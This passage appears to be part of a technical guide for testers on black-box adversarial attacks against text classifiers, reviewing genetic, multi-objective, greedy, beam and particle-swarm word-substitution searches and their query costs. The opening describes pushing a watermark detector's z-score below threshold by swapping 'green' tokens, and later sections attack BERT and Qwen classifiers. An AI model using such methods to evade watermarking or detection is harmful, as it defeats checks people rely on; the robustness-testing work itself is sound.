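z = (G − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

Unwatermarked text should have a z-score near zero. With N = 200 and γ = 0.25, chance gives about 50 green tokens, and a text with 110 has a z-score of 9.8. If the threshold is 4, the search must replace 36 green tokens with non-green ones, and each replacement lowers z by 0.16. These steps are equal and mostly add up, so z is easy to follow. The same test reported as a p-value (the probability of so many green tokens by chance) is much less useful to the search. At z = 4 the p-value is about 0.00003, so a reading rounded to two decimals stays at 0.00 until z is well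 below the threshold.

Software written for classifiers can mishandle detector scores such as likelihoods and z-values. If a model returns one number and the correct answer is also a number, TextAttack treats the task as a regression and, unless the tester sets a maximum score, counts a difference of 0.5 between the two as success. That threshold means little for a likelihood or a z-value, so testers of these detectors need to write their own success rule.

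### Keeping the edited text close to the original

All the formulas so far reward only a change in the target model's output. The search can also account for similarity to the original text through a hard constraint, a penalty in the fitness function, or a separate objective.

A hard constraint rejects versions beyond a limit and ignores similarity otherwise. Under a cap of 20% of words changed, a version that changes 5% and one that changes 19% are treated the same, so the constraint doesn't steer the search toward fewer edits. Alzantot and colleagues note that raising the cap would increase the success rate but lower the average quality.

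A penalty makes every edit cost something. For example:

F = 1 − p(true) − λ × (share of words changed)

It is hard to choose λ, the weight of the penalty on the fraction of words changed. Suppose version X of a 20-word review changes one word and reaches 1 − p(true) = 0.30, while version Y changes four words and reaches 0.45. Y ranks higher if λ is below 1, and X ranks higher if λ is above 1. The task doesn't determine which ranking is right. The penalty also causes a problem when the classifier rounds its scores. While the rounded p(true) stays at 1.00, every version has 1 − p(true) = 0, so the penalty makes the unedited text the fittest and pulls the search back to it.

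Singh and colleagues describe an earlier genetic algorithm whose fitness included cosine similarity to the original, and they suggest improving GAversary by penalising replacements. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) applies the idea in a particle swarm search. The search replaces words with associated ones reached through a chain of links, and its score also favours short chains.

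Multi-objective search avoids choosing λ in advance by scoring each version on several objectives separately. One version dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In the example, neither X nor Y dominates the other, since X has fewer edits and Y does more damage. A version that changes four words and reaches only 0.25 is worse than X on both objectives, so X dominates it. The versions that no other version dominates form the Pareto front. NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm for such problems, ranks the population by successive fronts and, within a front, prefers versions that lie far from their neighbours, which preserves a range of trade-offs.

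Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, applied NSGA-II to sentiment classifiers. Their fitness has three parts: the absolute change in the classifier's probability, the share of positions where the word matches the original, and the cosine similarity between sentence vectors. Using the absolute change is odd because it also rewards a version that makes the classifier more confident in the correct label. A population of 64 evolves for up to 60 generations. The algorithm still needs a weighted formula to pick one text from the final population. This formula multiplies the two similarity measures and divides by a language model's measure of how unnatural the text is, raised to the power 1.2.

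The experiments used three classifiers built on LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, and tested them with short film-review sentences (SST) and 1,000 IMDB reviews. The table shows success rates averaged over the three classifiers.

| Attack | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Word swaps from a neural network, plus typos | 65.67% | 36.45% |
| Word swaps from a neural network, no typos | 50.3% | 27.0% |
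| Word swaps from word vectors, no typos | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| DeepWordBug | 43.93% | 18.1% |

The headline results, in the first row, depend partly on typos, and on SST the plainest version of the attack does worse than DeepWordBug, which edits characters. On SST, Mathai and colleagues replaced about two words per text, compared with nearly six for DeepWordBug. But the attacks allow different edits, and they never ran their own algorithm with a single objective, so we can't tell from the table what the extra objectives contributed. They also give no query counts. The search stops only when the population no longer changes or the generations run out, so fooling the classifier early saves no queries, and a full run of 60 generations needs thousands of evaluations.

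Their abstract reports that users couldn't distinguish original from edited texts 94% of the time. But the 94% is the share of the 34 participants who gave both texts the same sentiment label, which is a weaker result. When asked about meaning, 85% judged the pairs similar.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, judged the results of Mathai and colleagues much weaker than those of single-objective attacks. That comparison relies on published figures for different classifiers. Their own algorithm, HydraText, removes the need for a final choice by changing the first objective:

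- f₁ = 1 if the model's label has changed, and 1 − p(true) otherwise
- f₂ = −(number of words changed)
- f₃ = sentence similarity to the original

Because f₁ is fixed at 1 for every successful text, there is no reward for pushing the probability further after the label changes. HydraText compares versions on f₁ and f₂ first and uses f₃ only to break ties. As a result, the population holds at most one version for each number of changed words, and at most one successful version, which is the attack's answer. Failed versions are still useful as starting points, because one with two changed words may need only one more change to beat a successful version with five.

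In each generation, HydraText picks a member at random and makes three new versions by adding a replacement, undoing one, or exchanging one for another. It does not use crossover, so it belongs to the wider family of evolutionary algorithms. Liu and colleagues report that, across 44,237 test cases with at most 6,000 queries each, its success rates were competitive with those of five earlier attacks and its edits were harder to notice.

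HydraText's dominance rule is also vulnerable to rounding. If the original and an edited version both score 1.00, they tie on f₁ and the original is better on f₂, so the algorithm discards the edit. The search can then only try single replacements until one changes the rounded score by itself. The label-only version of HydraText avoids this because, until the label flips, it uses the number of changed words as f₁. This keeps heavily edited texts that haven't flipped the label in the population.

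In the newest multi-objective work, Chen and colleagues use NSGA-II to search for the best sequence of three attacks out of seven, all label-only. The objectives are success rate and the share of words changed. The algorithm evaluates sequences on 100 film-review sentences against one BERT classifier, and Chen and colleagues then use one compromise sequence everywhere. Against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language model on questions from Yahoo, that sequence succeeded on 56.5% of texts, compared with 27.3% for a sequence chosen for success rate alone.

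This is weaker evidence for the second objective than it looks, because HQAAttack, one of the seven attacks, reached 55.8% on its own and changed fewer words. The good sequence runs HQAAttack first, while the poor one runs it second, after VIWHard has used part of the shared budget. On SST-2, another set of film-review sentences, the two sequences differ by only 1.2 points. The genetic algorithm may not have been necessary either, because only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 sequences exist. With a population of 30 and ten generations of 30 offspring, the search could have evaluated up to 330.

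## Choosing mutation, crossover and selection

Selection uses the fitness ranking to choose which existing texts to build on, and mutation and crossover turn those into new texts. Most genetic attacks on text take these three steps from the 2018 algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues and change one or two of them.

### The 2018 algorithm

The algorithm relies on a mutation routine called Perturb, which changes one word of a text in four steps:

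1. It picks a word at random, skipping common articles and prepositions. The chance of picking a word is proportional to the number of neighbours it has within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted word vectors.
2. It lists the word's eight nearest neighbours and drops any that lie further away than 0.5.
3. It tries each remaining neighbour in the sentence and keeps the four that a language model ranks highest.
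4. It submits those four versions to the target model and keeps the one with the highest probability of the wanted label.

Only the fourth step queries the classifier. The weighting in the first step favours words with many substitutes, whether or not the classifier relies on them. In a film review, "excellent" may matter far more than "evening", but if "excellent" has two close neighbours and "evening" has eight, Perturb picks "evening" four times as often.

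To build the starting population, the program runs Perturb 60 times on the original text. In each generation it queries the target model with all 60 versions and stops if the best one has the desired label. Otherwise it copies the best version unchanged into the next generation (elitism), so the best score can never get worse. For each of the other 59 places, it draws two parents with probability proportional to fitness. The child takes each word from either parent with equal probability (uniform crossover), and Perturb then changes one more word. The search stops after 20 generations.

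### One generation by hand

The scores in this example are invented. A classifier rates the sentence "A clever film with a moving final scene" positive with probability 0.96, and the tester wants to change the label to "negative". The population has four members, Perturb compares two substitutes instead of four, and each word may change only once. Of the five editable words, "clever" has six neighbours, "moving" five, "film" four, "final" three and "scene" two.

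| Member | Change | p(positive) | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clever → shrewd | 0.80 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 2 | film → flick | 0.85 | 0.15 | 30% |
| 3 | moving → touching | 0.90 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 4 | scene → sequence | 0.95 | 0.05 | 10% |

Each member's fitness is 1 − p(positive), and its chance of selection is its fitness divided by the total fitness of 0.50. The classifier still classifies every member as positive, so the search continues. Member 1 passes unchanged into the next generation, and random draws produce three children.

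The first child comes from members 1 and 2. They differ at two words, so crossover has four equally likely results. This child gets both edits, giving "A shrewd flick with a moving final scene". Perturb then picks "moving" to replace, which had a 50% chance because five of the ten remaining neighbours belong to that word. "Touching" would lower p(positive) to 0.60 and "stirring" to 0.52, so Perturb chooses "stirring".

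The second child takes "film" from member 3 and "moving" from member 2, which restores the original sentence. Perturb then replaces "clever" with "shrewd", which works better than "ingenious", so the child becomes a copy of member 1.

For the third child, the program draws member 1 as both parents, which happens 16% of the time, so crossover changes nothing. Perturb picks "scene", and both substitutes are worse than the original word, since "sequence" raises p(positive) from 0.80 to 0.83 and "episode" raises it to 0.86. The published algorithm still inserts "sequence", the better of the two. OpenAttack's version would leave the text unchanged, making a third copy of member 1, and TextAttack's would try other words.

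| New member | Changed words | p(positive) | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (kept) | shrewd | 0.80 | 0.20 | 19% |
| 2 | shrewd, flick, stirring | 0.52 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 3 | shrewd | 0.80 | 0.20 | 19% |
| 4 | shrewd, sequence | 0.83 | 0.17 | 16% |

The generation took ten queries, four to score the old population and six to compare substitutes. The lowest p(positive) fell from 0.80 to 0.52, and one more good edit would probably flip the label. But all four members now contain "shrewd". Crossover can't bring back "clever" because no member has it, and mutation can't because that word has already changed once. If the only adversarial examples keep "clever", the search can no longer reach them after a single generation.

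### What 97% against 52% shows

Alzantot and colleagues took 1,000 IMDB reviews that an LSTM classified correctly and allowed changes to at most 20% of the words. The genetic algorithm fooled the classifier on 97% of them and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A baseline that applied Perturb repeatedly to a single text, with no population or crossover, succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. They credit the difference to population-based optimisation.

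The two methods had very different query budgets, though. One run of the baseline on a 100-word review can change at most 20 words, which costs at most 80 queries. The genetic algorithm uses up to 240 queries on its starting population and up to 296 on each generation: 60 to score the members and 4 for each of 59 mutations. Over 20 generations that makes 6,160, enough for 77 runs of the baseline. Each run would take a different path, because Perturb picks its words at random. If every review had the same 52% chance of falling in each run, five runs would be enough to match the genetic algorithm:

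1 − 0.48⁵ ≈ 0.97

Some reviews are harder than others, so five restarts would do worse than this in practice. But the budget allowed 77, and the paper reports no baseline with restarts. The gain could have come from crossover, from keeping a population, or from more attempts.

The second test used SNLI, where the classifier decides whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The attack could edit only the second sentence. It succeeded on 70% of 500 pairs and changed 23% of the words. Alzantot and colleagues did not run the baseline here because, they write, it fails to achieve any success under the 25% cap on changed words. The edited sentences average nine words, so the attack could change only two words in a typical pair.

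A search space this small hardly needs a genetic algorithm. With four substitutes for every word, a nine-word sentence has 36 versions with one change and 576 with two. Trying all 612 would use about a tenth of the queries of a full genetic run and would find every successful one. The 70% therefore mostly reflects the search space.

### Experiments that come closer to isolating crossover

A clean test of crossover would remove it and keep the population, selection rule, mutation and query budget the same. The simplest way is to make each child a copy of one parent before mutating it. A stricter version is the "headless chicken" test, which *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011) applied to a genetic algorithm that designs small neural networks. This test keeps crossover but replaces one parent with a new random individual. If crossover is just a way of making large random changes,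 the headless version should do equally well. Ordinary crossover did better on both benchmark tasks in that study, but this is weak evidence about text. For text, the random parent could be a randomly edited copy of the original.

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest experiment for text. The attack has label-only access and starts from a heavily edited text that already fools the classifier, then tries to reduce the number of edits. It estimates from past queries how much each word matters. A local search uses these estimates to revise the least important edits, and a recombination step uses them to choose each word of a child from its two parents. The experiment replaced each step in turn with the plain operator from an earlier genetic attack, using a BERT classifier, IMDB reviews and 2,000 queries per text.

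| Version | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 81.5% | 3.4% |
| Plain crossover instead of recombination | 81.3% | 3.7% |
| Random mutation instead of local search | 79.1% | 6.1% |

The better mutation raised the success rate roughly ten times as much as the better crossover did. The 0.2-point difference between the crossovers is two reviews out of 1,000. The experiment compares two kinds of crossover but has no run without it. Yu and colleagues also tried a population of one, which makes crossover impossible. The attack then changed many more words, but that setting also removes the other benefits of a population.

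For the earlier attack, *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) reports that adding the genetic stage lowered the perturbation rate by 4.4 points and raised sentence similarity by 0.16. This shows that the stage as a whole is useful, but the ablation adds selection, crossover and mutation together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

HydraText, a multi-objective search without crossover, was competitive with five earlier attacks. Overall, there is little evidence that crossover helps in text attacks. Testers who build their own search should improve the mutation first, and compare results with and without crossover at the same query budget.

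### Other ways to mutate

Genetic attacks differ most in how they pick the word to change and where they get its substitute. They also differ in whether they score each substitute with the target model before choosing one.

| Algorithm | Which word changes | Where substitutes come from | Target model scores each substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | Random, weighted by number of neighbours | Nearest word vectors, filtered by a language model | Yes |
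| GAversary | Random, with equal chances except for stop-words | Words that fit the gap | Yes |
| Mathai and colleagues, rewriting version | Whichever the rewriting model alters | The rewriting model | No |

Scoring every substitute uses several times as many queries per mutation, but it identifies the most effective one. A mutation chosen without scoring uses only one query, to score the finished child, and is usually less effective.

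GAversary (Singh et al., 2026) keeps the guided mutation of the 2018 algorithm but draws its candidates from the masked context. If the chosen word already has a replacement, the new one overwrites it. Crossover works on the stored lists of replacements, copying each entry from either parent with a 50% chance. If both parents have an entry for the same position, the child gets one of the two. This produces the same children with the same probabilities as uniform crossover on full texts, so the lists save memory and copying but don't change the search.

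GAversary applies its mutation five times to each member of the starting population, whereas the 2018 algorithm applies Perturb once. The resulting members are more varied, but creating them takes five times as many queries. Singh and colleagues give the population size as 60 in their description of the method and as 20 in their list of settings, so anyone reproducing the work should check the published code.

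Because GAversary never undoes an edit, its starting population also largely determines how many words it changes. Five edits change 25% of the words in a 20-word sentence, or slightly fewer if two edits fall on the same word. Singh and colleagues report 20% to 21% for film-review sentences. For AG News, five edits change 12% of a 43-word text, and they report 12% to 13%. The close match suggests that many of the successful texts came from the starting population or soon after it, before crossover could contribute much.

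Mathai and colleagues used a neural network to rewrite whole sentences. They trained it to reproduce its input and took its five most probable outputs. The first is generally the sentence itself, and the others differ from it by a word or two. As noted earlier, these neural-network word swaps beat swaps from word vectors by 11 points on SST. When half the population had typos, the advantage shrank to about 2 points. The rewriting model also took 3 seconds per generation, compared with 0.5 for word vectors. Part of its advantage probably comes from looser edits, since only the word-vector swaps had to meet a minimum similarity of 0.6. Its training data also included the test texts, which helps it write fluent variants of them but gives it no information about the classifier.

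Another approach is to mutate only the words that strongly affect the target model's output. Singh and colleagues describe an earlier genetic algorithm that finds these words by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the output changes, then replaces them in every member of the population. This avoids editing words with little influence, such as "evening", but it replaces every influential word even when replacing fewer would be enough.

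*Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (2022) reduces the number of changed words in a text that already fools the classifier. Starting with K changed words, it restores the least vulnerable one and runs a genetic algorithm on the other K − 1 positions. If that succeeds, it restores the next word and repeats. It returns the last version that still fooled the classifier. Mutation is part of crossover. At each position the child usually takes a parent's word, but with a small probability it takes a new one from the candidate list.

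Li and Yang added their rules for ranking and replacing words to a variant of the 2018 algorithm, attacked 1,000 texts from each test set, and report a large gain. On IMDB, their attack reduced accuracy to 13.6% with an average of 212 queries, while the ordinary genetic attack reduced it to 45.7% with 6,493. However, their attack changed 7.6% of the words, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary one. They also copied the figures for the ordinary attack from another paper, so the two programs differ in more than the added rules. Those other differences probably don't explain the whole gap in queries, but the exact effect of the rules is uncertain.

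Another flaw in Perturb is that it looks up neighbours and language-model scores for the already edited text. This allows the same drift as a sentence-similarity check against the previous version. After three changes to one word, the result can lie up to 1.5 from the original. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, add that the set of allowed texts becomes hard to define, because one change can allow or rule out another. They instead fix a list of substitutes for each word of the original text. The reimplementation by Morris and colleagues bans a second change to any word. Another genetic algorithm in the same library, TextAttack, is based on a 2019 paper and allows up to five replacements at one position by default, so it needs a similarity check against the original text.

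### When crossover joins the wrong edits

Two edits that work well separately can clash when crossover combines them. Suppose a review describes an evening as "good and enjoyable". One parent changes "good" to "pleasant", and the other changes "enjoyable" to "pleasant". Both parents read naturally and passed the language-model filter, but a child with both edits describes the evening as "pleasant and pleasant". As noted earlier, the effects of two helpful edits on the classifier can also cancel out.

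Single-point crossover reduces clashes between neighbouring words. It cuts both texts at one random position and joins the beginning of one parent to the end of the other. In a 20-word text, a given pair of adjacent words comes from different parents in 5% of children, compared with 50% under uniform crossover. Words at opposite ends of the text almost always come from different parents, so distant edits that depend on each other still get separated. Mathai and colleagues use single-point crossover, as does the 2019 algorithm in TextAttack.

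A similar effect appears in graph colouring, the problem of colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour. *Variations on Memetic Algorithms for Graph Coloring Problems* (2014) warns that crossover can destroy the structure that made a solution good, and finds that it works better when the parents aren't too different. Whether this carries over to text is an open question, but testers can easily count the words that differ between two parents.

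### Children that break the constraints

A child can exceed the cap on changed words even when neither parent does, and under uniform crossover this happens often. For example, suppose a 100-word review has a cap of 20 changes, and two parents each use all 20 at different positions. The child inherits each of the 40 edits with a 50% chance, so it exceeds the cap 44% of the time. If mutation then adds another edit, this rises to 56%.

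Alzantot and colleagues count a final text over the cap as a failure, which wastes the queries spent on reaching it. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) repairs the child after mutation by undoing randomly chosen edits until it meets the cap. The repair always succeeds, but it may undo the most effective edits. Yoo and colleagues redraw the child up to 20 times, as described earlier, and copy a parent if every retry fails. This almost always works for the cap alone, since each draw has a 44% chance of failing and 21 failures in a row are extremely unlikely. Sentence-similarity limits are harder to meet because most combinations of two heavily edited parents may fail them. The program then often copies parents, and the population fills up with duplicates. The version in OpenAttack has no cap and makes no check after crossover, so testers who use it have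 to filter the results themselves.

### Near-copies and selection pressure

The starting population can contain duplicates. Perturb always keeps the same best substitute for a given word, so the population can start with no more distinct members than the text has editable words. In a nine-word sentence with five editable words, 60 members would include about twelve copies of each version. When a text has more words than the population has members, some words can be left out of the starting edits. The 2019 algorithm in TextAttack builds one starting member for each word, then keeps only the first ones that fit in the population. With a population of 60 and a 215-word review, it uses queries on every word but keeps edits to only the first 60. Mutation can edit the other words later.

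Strong selection pressure makes duplicates spread, as in the worked example, where one early edit took over the population. If the pressure is too weak, good edits don't spread and the search drifts. The softmax temperature controls the pressure, but its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Tournament selection, which Mathai and colleagues use, doesn't depend on that scale. It picks t members at random and takes the fittest, so a larger t makes the search greedier (artint.info, *4.7 Population-Based Methods*). In a population of 60, the best member wins about 3% of tournaments with t = 2 and 8% with t = 5, whether the fitness values are near 0.001 or near 0.5.

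Population size matters just as much when queries are limited. Yu and colleagues ran the 2018 algorithm on IMDB reviews with 2,000 queries per text and populations of 30 and four. It succeeded on 35.5% of texts and changed 3.4% of the words with 30 members, compared with 88.2% and 9.4% with four.

The likely reason is that crossover adds no edits on average, so the number of changed words grows by only about one per generation. With the four substitutes per word that Yu and colleagues allowed, a population of 30 uses roughly 150 queries per generation, so a budget of 2,000 queries allows about 13 generations. That is almost never enough for a review that needs 20 changes. A population of four uses about 20 queries per generation, so the same budget allows about 100 generations. The smaller population explores fewer combinations and produces more heavily edited texts, but it makes enough edits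 to change the label.

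## Spending a fixed query budget, and comparing with simpler searches

Testers can calculate before a run how many generations a query budget allows at a given population size. They can use the same calculation to see how much a genetic algorithm must gain from its population to be worth using, because simpler searches need far fewer queries.

### Counting the queries

By the count given earlier, the 2018 algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues can use up to 6,160 queries on one text, but 1,200 of them are unnecessary. In every generation it resubmits all 60 members to measure their fitness, although the mutation step has already submitted each of these texts. Storing the scores from the mutation step would avoid these repeated queries.

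Without the repeats, the starting population uses 60 × 4 = 240 queries and each generation uses 59 × 4 = 236. Twenty generations bring the total to 240 + 20 × 236 = 4,960.

With stored scores, a budget of B queries, a population of S and K substitutes per mutation, the number of generations is

(B − S × K) / ((S − 1) × K), rounded down.

| Population | Queries for the starting population | Queries per generation | Generations within 1,000 queries |
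|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 240 | 236 | 3 |
| 20 | 80 | 76 | 12 |
| 10 | 40 | 36 | 26 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 82 |

Every row allows about 250 mutations, because each mutation takes four queries. The population size only determines whether the search spreads them over many versions of the text or accumulates them in a few. If each generation changes about one more word, a population of 60 reaches about four changes within 1,000 queries, which is enough for a 20-word sentence with a 20% cap on changed words but rarely for a 100-word review. A population of 20 gets close to the 15 or so changes in Alzantot and colleagues' successful attacks on reviews.

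Submitting fewer substitutes per mutation also allows more mutations within the budget. With two substitutes instead of four, 1,000 queries allow 500 mutations instead of 250, but each mutation chooses the best word from fewer options.

**Caching** means storing every submitted text with its score, so that the program never queries the same text twice. It saves most on short texts. In the earlier example of a nine-word sentence with five editable words, the program submits 240 texts for the 60 starting mutations, but only 20 of them are different. Papers can differ on whether a cached answer counts as a query, so a reader comparing query counts needs to know which rule each paper used. If a detector's score varies from one query to the next, the cache keeps any noise in the first score.

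**Early stopping** saves queries. The published algorithm checks for success only once per generation, but a program that checks each substitute's label can stop as soon as one flips. It can also abandon a stalled run and use the remaining queries to start again. Singh and colleagues first ran GAversary for 100 generations and saw no improvement after 20. Before abandoning a run, a tester should rule out rounding as the reason for a flat score.

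Failed attacks matter most for the total cost. If a share s of the attacks succeeds with an average of q queries, and every failure uses the whole budget B, the average cost per text is

s × q + (1 − s) × B.

If an attack succeeds on 40% of inputs, using 300 queries on average when it succeeds and the full budget of 1,000 when it fails, it averages 720 queries per input. A paper that averages only over successes would report 300.

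### How the rival searches spend their queries

Word importance ranking first estimates how much each word matters, usually by deleting the words one at a time and recording how far the score falls. It then works down the list, trying each permitted substitute for a word and keeping the best. Ranking a 150-word review takes 150 queries, and trying five candidates for each of six words takes another 30. The total of 180 is less than the 2018 genetic algorithm uses for its starting population. The search needs few queries because it ranks the words only once, from the original text, and keeps every replacement it makes.

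Plain greedy search tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best change and repeats. This accounts for cases where one replacement makes another word more important, but each round takes as many queries as the number of words times the number of substitutes per word. Beam search keeps several texts after each round instead of one. With a width of eight, it tries every further change to each of the eight best texts.

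Particle swarm optimization is the search method most similar to the genetic algorithm. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to text. Each member of the population, called a particle, is an edited version of the text. The program records the best version each particle has reached and the best version reached by any particle. In each round, a particle may copy words from its own best version and then from the overall best. The chance of moving toward its own best falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the run, while the chance of moving toward the overall best rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the particles explore separately at first and converge later. Each particle may then mutate, with a probability of 1 minus twice the share of words already changed, which is 80% when a tenth of the words have changed and zero when half have.

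Anyone who reimplements the method should check the formula for velocity, the number that sets the chance of copying each word. A search that moves toward good versions needs a higher velocity where a particle's word differs from the best versions, but the formula as printed lowers it there and raises it where the words already match. For a word that differs from both best versions, the velocity approaches −2, which gives a 12% chance of copying.

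Yoo and colleagues list how each method's query count grows. In the table, W is the number of words, T the number of substitutes per word, p the population size (60) and g the number of rounds (20). The last two columns assume five substitutes per word.

| Search | Most queries, approximately | 20 words | 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion | W + W × T | 120 | 900 |
| Greedy search | W² × T | 2,000 | 112,500 |
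| Beam search, width 8 | 8 × W² × T | 16,000 | 900,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 120,000 | 900,000 |

These are upper limits, and a search that succeeds early uses far fewer queries. A greedy search that changes five words in the 150-word text needs about 3,750 queries. The genetic algorithm's limit doesn't depend on text length, but longer texts usually need more changes and therefore more generations.

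### The 2020 benchmark

Yoo and colleagues gave all the searches the same permitted edits and constraints, so differences in the results come from the search method. They attacked BERT on Yelp, MR and the sentence pairs of SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR. With the three sources of substitutes described earlier, this made 15 comparisons. Both population methods used 60 members and at most 20 rounds, and no search could change a word twice. The table shows three of the nine comparisons for BERT. The query counts are averages over successful attacks, with no limit on queries.

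| Search | Yelp, word vectors: success | Queries | MR, HowNet: success | Queries | SNLI, HowNet: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 48.8% | 49 | 82.6% | 30 |
| Ranking by gradient | 33.2% | 55 | 56.6% | 46 | 68.4% | 25 |
| Ranking by masking | 33.2% | 187 | 53.6% | 58 | 85.1% | 47 |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 53.6% | 59 | 84.8% | 47 |
| Ranking by PWWS | 35.3% | 259 | 73.6% | 205 | 86.9% | 116 |
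| Greedy search | 39.5% | 810 | 78.6% | 214 | 87.3% | 77 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 42.0% | 2,857 | 80.6% | 392 | 89.2% | 97 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 81.2% | 632 | 89.4% | 125 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 80.0% | 1,670 | 89.0% | 477 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 82.4% | 2,039 | 89.1% | 398 |

Ranking by masking replaces each word with a placeholder instead of deleting it. PWWS also tries every substitute for every word before it sets the order, which improves the ranking but uses more queries. Ranking by gradient requires the model's weights, so it can't be used with black-box access.

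On Yelp, the genetic algorithm's success rate was about 4 percentage points higher than that of ranking by deletion, but it used 27 times as many queries. Greedy search did better than the genetic algorithm with less than a sixth of its queries. Beam search with a width of eight did better still, with about 9% more queries than the genetic algorithm. Particle swarm had the highest success rate but used by far the most queries. Across the benchmark, it used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search, excluding one extreme case, and its success rate was only 1.2% higher on average.

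The genetic algorithm beat beam search with a width of eight in only one of the 15 comparisons, by 0.4 percentage points on 500 film-review sentences, a difference of about two sentences. It used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15. Yoo and colleagues conclude that it is generally strictly worse than beam search.

The comparison with plain greedy search is less one-sided. The genetic algorithm had the higher success rate in ten of the 15 comparisons, nine of them on the short texts of MR and SNLI. Its margin there was usually a point or two, and at most 6.2 points. It also beat ranking by deletion in 14 of the 15. The exception was BERT on Yelp with HowNet, where the genetic algorithm succeeded on 89.3% of reviews with 11,015 queries and ranking by deletion succeeded on 91.9% with 364.

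On the Yelp reviews that every search flipped with word-vector substitutes, the genetic algorithm changed 5.1% of the words, compared with 6.9% for ranking by deletion and 3.2% for beam search. Greedy and beam search compare every available change in each round, so they find short combinations that ranking by deletion misses.

### What happens under a cap

Yoo and colleagues also measured how many texts each search had flipped as the query limit rose, up to 20,000 on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, the ranking methods flipped many texts with few queries. Greedy and beam search overtook them as the limit rose, and the genetic algorithm and particle swarm lagged behind.

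At the smallest budgets, replacing words in random order worked better than ranking them by deletion or masking, since ranking uses one query per word before it changes anything. With 100 queries, a tester can't finish ranking the words in a 150-word review. At all but the smallest budgets, ranking was worth the queries it used.

SNLI was the exception. Its texts are so short, and often have so few permitted substitutes, that trying all the substitutes can take fewer queries than ranking the words. With word-vector substitutes, greedy search needed 7 queries per success on SNLI, compared with 22 for ranking by deletion, and succeeded slightly more often.

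These curves are stronger evidence against the 2018 settings than against genetic algorithms in general. Yoo and colleagues kept the population at 60 for every budget, which leaves room for almost no generations when the budget is small. They also let each mutation try every permitted substitute instead of the best four, which explains the 11,015 queries with HowNet's long word lists. A smaller population and fewer candidates would probably have improved the results at small budgets, but it is less clear that they would have closed a gap of 27 to 1.

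Zang and colleagues also compared particle swarm with the genetic algorithm, using the same population size and number of rounds for both. With WordNet substitutes against BERT, particle swarm succeeded on 96.2% of IMDB reviews and the genetic algorithm on 92.9%. However, particle swarm uses more queries per round, so the two methods did not have equal query budgets. In the results table, the six success rates for the genetic algorithm with HowNet are identical to the six for particle swarm with word vectors, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

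### Making the ranking cheaper

Most later work on attacks with score access improves word importance ranking. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) replaced the deletion queries with two sources of information that need fewer queries. One is an attention model, a separate classifier that assigns a weight to each word. They trained it on a different data set from the target model's, for example on Yelp for an attack on IMDB. It weights all the words of a text in one pass without querying the target model.

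The other is locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar texts into the same bucket. For each word, the program builds one text per substitute, converts the texts to vectors and hashes them. It then submits only one text from each bucket, on the assumption that similar texts have similar effects on the classifier. The word's importance is the largest fall in score multiplied by the attention weight. If a word has 30 substitutes that fall into six buckets, measuring its importance takes six queries instead of 30.

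They compared this ranking with the 2018 genetic attack in that attack's own search space, which is the most direct comparison available. The table shows the results against BERT. MNLI is a set of sentence pairs similar to SNLI.

| Test set | Genetic attack: success | Queries | Attention and hashing: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 66.3% | 7,945 | 71.1% | 379 |
| Yelp | 85.0% | 6,078 | 84.4% | 274 |
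| MNLI | 83.8% | 1,547 | 81.9% | 43 |

The genetic attack needed at least 20 times as many queries and gained at most two points. It did far better on Yelp here than in the 2020 benchmark, where its success rate was 37.6%, and the looser constraints probably explain most of the difference. But the new method requires a data set similar to the target model's, which an outsider may not have for an unusual task.

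The ranking had a modest effect on the success rate. On IMDB, with PWWS's search space, random order succeeded on 90.5% of reviews with 508 queries, compared with 96.4% and 563 for the full method. The ranking helped more by reducing edits, as random order changed 13.3% of the words and the full method 7.5%. Maheshwary and colleagues also tested fixed budgets of up to 2,500 queries on 500 texts. At 1,000 queries, their method flipped the labels of at least 200 more IMDB reviews than the best competing method.

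*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reuses results from earlier attacks on other texts. It keeps a table of how far each substitution lowered the score. When the same word comes up again, it submits only the substitutes whose past effects were significantly larger than that of a reference substitute near the top 30% mark. Against BERT on IMDB, this cut the average number of queries from TextFooler's 694 to 502, with almost the same after-attack accuracy (11.7% against 11.2%). Under fixed budgets, from 30 queries on MR up to 2,500 on IMDB and Yelp, it flipped several times as many texts as TextFooler and PWWS when the budget was low, but the three methods' results converged as the budget rose.

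Reusing answers complicates a per-text budget, because queries made for early texts in a run reduce the number needed for later ones. The average number of queries per text therefore depends on how many texts the tester attacks. A genetic algorithm could use the same kind of table to choose which substitutes to submit when it mutates a text.

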